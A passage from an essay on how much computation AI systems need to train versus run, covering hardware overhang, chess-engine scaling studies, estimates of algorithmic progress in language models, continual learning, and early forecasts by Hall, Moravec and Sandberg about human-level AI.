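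training ÷ running = 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens

At 100 tokens a second, one copy of Llama 3 would have to write for more than 14,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. The gap has grown since Llama 3's release in 2024. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its size is undisclosed, but if it uses a trillion parameters per token, the same calculation gives 250 trillion tokens, or 79,000 years of writing.

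Because of this gap, a 2007 supercomputer was fast enough to run a modern language model but far too slow to train one. BlueGene/L did 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, 20 times what Llama 3 70B needs to write 100 tokens a second. Training the model on the same machine would have taken about 700 years, even with the complete training method and all the training text.

Moravec foresaw this division of labour in 1998. He expected large factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's processing power to do the learning. Manufacturers would then copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors.

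Someone with a bigger computer can't improve a trained model just by adding parameters, because the new weights have no learned values. If they are all zero, the model gives the same answers as before, and if they are random, they disrupt what it already does well. Developers can reduce the training a larger model needs by starting from an old model's weights, but they still have to train it. Without more training, extra hardware can only run more copies of the model or let it reason for longer.

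More training can improve a model without making it larger. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the improvements came from reinforcement learning and other training applied to that base model.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

Hall expected early software to need more hardware than mature software, but didn't say how much more. Chess is a good place to measure the difference because ratings make it possible to compare programs written decades apart. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

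Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how much computing power a later chess program would have needed to reach Kasparov's rating. Stockfish 8, from 2016, played 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. It reached that rating at a speed that a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could manage. Hippke repeated the work with better speed measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), which moved the date to 1997. The desktop programs available at the time didn't play that well until about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

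In the second experiment, Stockfish needed to examine between 70,000 and 140,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue examined 200 million per second, so it examined about 2,000 times as many positions in one second as Stockfish needed for a whole move. Stockfish may do more work on each position, which would make the saving in computation smaller. Hippke's own estimate of the saving is a factor of 100 to 1,000.

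In tests of the chess program Stockfish, good software could not make up for very slow hardware. Halving the program's computation lowered its rating by only 14 points at high speeds but by 335 points at the slowest speeds tested, enough for the faster copy to win about 87 per cent of the points in a match.

Hippke also tried old programs on new machines. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, so the results couldn't show how much weaker it was. In a closer contest between the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, the older version needed 32 times as much computation to play equally well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) estimates that home processors became eight times as fast over those years and attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement in play to software. All the games were very short, and software's share might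 differ in longer ones.

These results support Hall, since the first program to reach the human level needed far more computing than later ones. But chess is a single game with an exact score. Hippke also found that programs built on neural networks adapted less well to old computers. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play equally well on a 1990s Pentium.

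### How fast language models become more efficient

Hall's claim was about running a mind, and there is less evidence on that than on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what it costs to run models that reach a given score. It concentrates on models with published weights, which any company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to the real cost. It then divides out the falling price of hardware to isolate the effect of better software. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the study found that the computation needed for the same ability falls to about a third of the previous year's level each year. If that rate held, an early human-level AI that needed 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would need 10<sup>15</sup> a little over four years later.

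Some of this saving is deliberate. A small model costs less to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the cheapest training for the same accuracy would use. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han note that leading models may learn from up to 100 times as much data as the cheapest training would use. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Distillation works only once the large model exists, so the first version of any new ability will probably need more hardware than later ones.

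Estimates for training vary much more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. One of his examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the model that reached each score with the least training computation, and estimates that the fall might be 60-fold a year.

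Part of the disagreement may come from scale. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods cut training computation 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without many of these methods. Even after adding results from other studies, they could explain a saving of less than 100-fold.

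Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the missing progress to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which helps large models more than small ones. *LSTMs*, which many language models used before 2017, process text one token at a time. *Transformers* use attention to relate tokens to each other directly. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation that an LSTM did to reach a low standard of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the 2023 level of the long-run trend among notable models, gives a saving of about 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers, together with a better balance between model size and training data, accounts for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

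The extrapolation is very long, because none of the study's models had more than 29 million parameters. A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, adds that the study tested only six innovations out of more than 40. Still, the result shows why progress can look fast or slow depending on the size of the models compared.

Better data may matter more than better methods. Patel and Han took a typical model design and a typical collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. Newer text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Much of the work on design was about making very large training runs possible, and that benefit doesn't appear in small models, so they don't conclude that the work was unimportant.

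| Source | What became more efficient | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model of given ability | 3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Training small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, including data | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Training the most efficient model at each score | 60-fold |

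These gains quickly bring new abilities to ordinary computers. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests, though these tests probably overstate small models' abilities. Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Many of these models, however, need far more memory than a gaming card has.

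### The program around the model

A model's score also depends on the ordinary software that connects it to a task. This software determines what information the model receives, what it can look up again later and how its answers become actions. In the programming tests by Yang and colleagues, a small change to this software turned a loss of 8.6 percentage points into a gain of 3.6. The changed software submitted the model's first attempt whenever the model failed to choose among several.

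A programmer can make a change like that without training anything. An early human-level AI might fall short of a person at first just because its developers have not yet found the best software to put around it.

### Learning after training

People keep learning after they start work. Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that employers often say new staff take six months or more to become useful. In that time they learn how the organisation fits together, how to work with their colleagues and which mistakes to watch for, little of which is written down.

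Current models don't learn this way. Praising a model for a good answer doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The model can use its record of the current session, but the next session starts without that record. Saved notes help, but Patel doubts that they can teach a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once, write down what went wrong and pass the notes to another beginner.

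A shortage of memory is not the main reason. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens, in six months of full-time work. Llama 3 70B's record grows by 320 kilobytes for every token:

2.7 million tokens × 320 kilobytes ≈ 860 gigabytes

Three Rubin chips could hold that and read all of it in 13 milliseconds, fast enough for more than 70 tokens a second. Newer models need much less space per token. Video needs more space. At about a million tokens an hour, 1,000 hours of it would fill 15 Vera Rubin racks.

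Models also make poor use of very long records. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model trained on short texts may do worse when customers give it long ones. Better training might solve this, and a model could then learn a job without any change to its weights.

Putting the knowledge into the weights by ordinary training takes a great many examples. The coding tool Cursor has a feature that keeps learning which edits programmers accept, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing for everyone. New training can also overwrite old skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The brain seems to avoid this with two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the cortex changes slowly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning,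 and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He has a stake in this claim, having co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

One promising method is *self-distillation*. After a week's work, a model has a long record that helps it do the job. Developers use the model with this record as the teacher and the same model without it as the student. They adjust the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's. Nobody has to score the work, and the student learns the useful lessons instead of memorising a transcript.

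### Why a bigger machine doesn't fix slow learning

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 50,000 and a million times as much. A shortage of hardware might seem to explain this gap, because larger models learn more from each token and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters.

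A formula from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla suggests otherwise. It predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

error = E + A ÷ N<sup>0.34</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>0.28</sup>

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. The last two terms are about equal in a model whose balance of size and data needs the least computing to train. If N were infinite, the size term would vanish and the data term could nearly double without making the model less accurate, so developers could use between an eighth and a ninth as much data. The gap in data use between models and people is thousands of times larger than that saving, so adding parameters to current models can't close it.

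Patel argues that evolution did not do most of a person's training in advance, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a model that fills terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good learning rules, in which case the difference between people and models would be in software.

Hardware could still help an AI learn more from scarce experience. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, beats novice human players after two hours with a new Atari game because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real move. A future AI might similarly practise its job in simulations at night. This would take far more computation than just running the model, and nobody yet knows how to simulate most workplaces well enough.

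Companies mostly make up for AI's slow learning by teaching skills in advance. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an industry that builds practice tasks for using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this would make little sense if AI that learns like a human were close, since it could pick up those skills on the job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that the need for data will slow progress but doubts that it will stop AI research from speeding up.

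### Did hardware or ideas set the pace?

Moravec believed that a lack of computing power had held AI back. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second. As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, each group bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and computers soon began to read printed text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

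The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections. First, if computing power were all that mattered, funders could have sped up AI by sacking most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Second, Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields already known to need a lot of computing. Many researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems they thought were hard because of a lack of knowledge.

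Moravec replied that moving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI laboratories to the remaining 1 per cent would have given those laboratories 100 times as much computing power, a lead of about seven years, but that the field would have lost most of its funding in the political fallout. He also thought his colleagues were wrong to believe they could reproduce intelligence from conscious reasoning alone, because most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

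*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of a talk with Carl Shulman, makes the case for the importance of ideas. Computers had become a billion times as powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not made a similar leap. Software advances had often produced bigger jumps than hardware advances. Sandberg suggested that important ideas are rare and have to come in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

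The history of language models partly supports both the view that software held AI back and the view that hardware did. The transformer was a new idea that better hardware alone would not have produced. But its advantage over LSTMs is modest in small models, so researchers with 1990s computers might have tried it and seen little reason to continue. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, similarly reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. The hardware needed to run a capable model therefore existed before the software did, and long before the hardware needed to discover and train one.

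### Hardware to spare

Shulman and Sandberg argue in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) that whether the hardware or the ideas come last affects what happens after the first human-level AI. If researchers have the right ideas early and are waiting for hardware, they will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. Running it will take nearly all the computing power they have, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves. If the ideas come last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, so the developers of the first AI can immediately run many copies, or run one much faster than a person. This surplus of computing power is the *hardware overhang* that Hippke tried to measure in chess.

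Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. A sudden arrival would be more dangerous because people would have little time to make the AI safe. Salamon (2011) also listed spare hardware as one reason to expect rapid progress once human-level AI exists.

In Hall's 2007 scenario, one AI uses all of a top supercomputer, leaving no surplus hardware. Training a current model takes far more hardware than running it, whereas Shulman and Sandberg argue as if the two needed the same amount. Since a cluster big enough to train a model can usually run many copies of it, there could be a large surplus even if hardware were the last requirement to be met. The surplus would be smaller if the first version had to reason at great length to reach human level.

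### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers because writing programs automatically was one of the least developed parts of AI in 2007. His forecast hasn't had a full test, since no AI yet does everything a person can, but automatic programming has so far come early. OpenAI's agents already complete many of its researchers' coding tasks, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* suggests that this raises people's output. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

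Much secretarial work consists of using websites and office programs. Patel points out that AI has improved at this more slowly than at coding, although a computer can check the results of both. A developer can have a thousand agents practise at once on identical copies of a programming task, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. AI also needed far more experience than people do to learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and even counting the 16 years before that, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 times as much data.

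Hall's forecast was one reason he was calm, because AI secretaries and truck drivers would not be able to improve their own software. That reason is now much weaker. In the same passage, though, he wrote that a well-designed AI would probably program better than a person of otherwise similar ability, which describes current models better than his forecast does.

Moravec had put the abilities in a more accurate order nine years earlier. He pictured human skills as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improved, with arithmetic in the lowlands and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. The last peaks to be covered would be moving around, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people.
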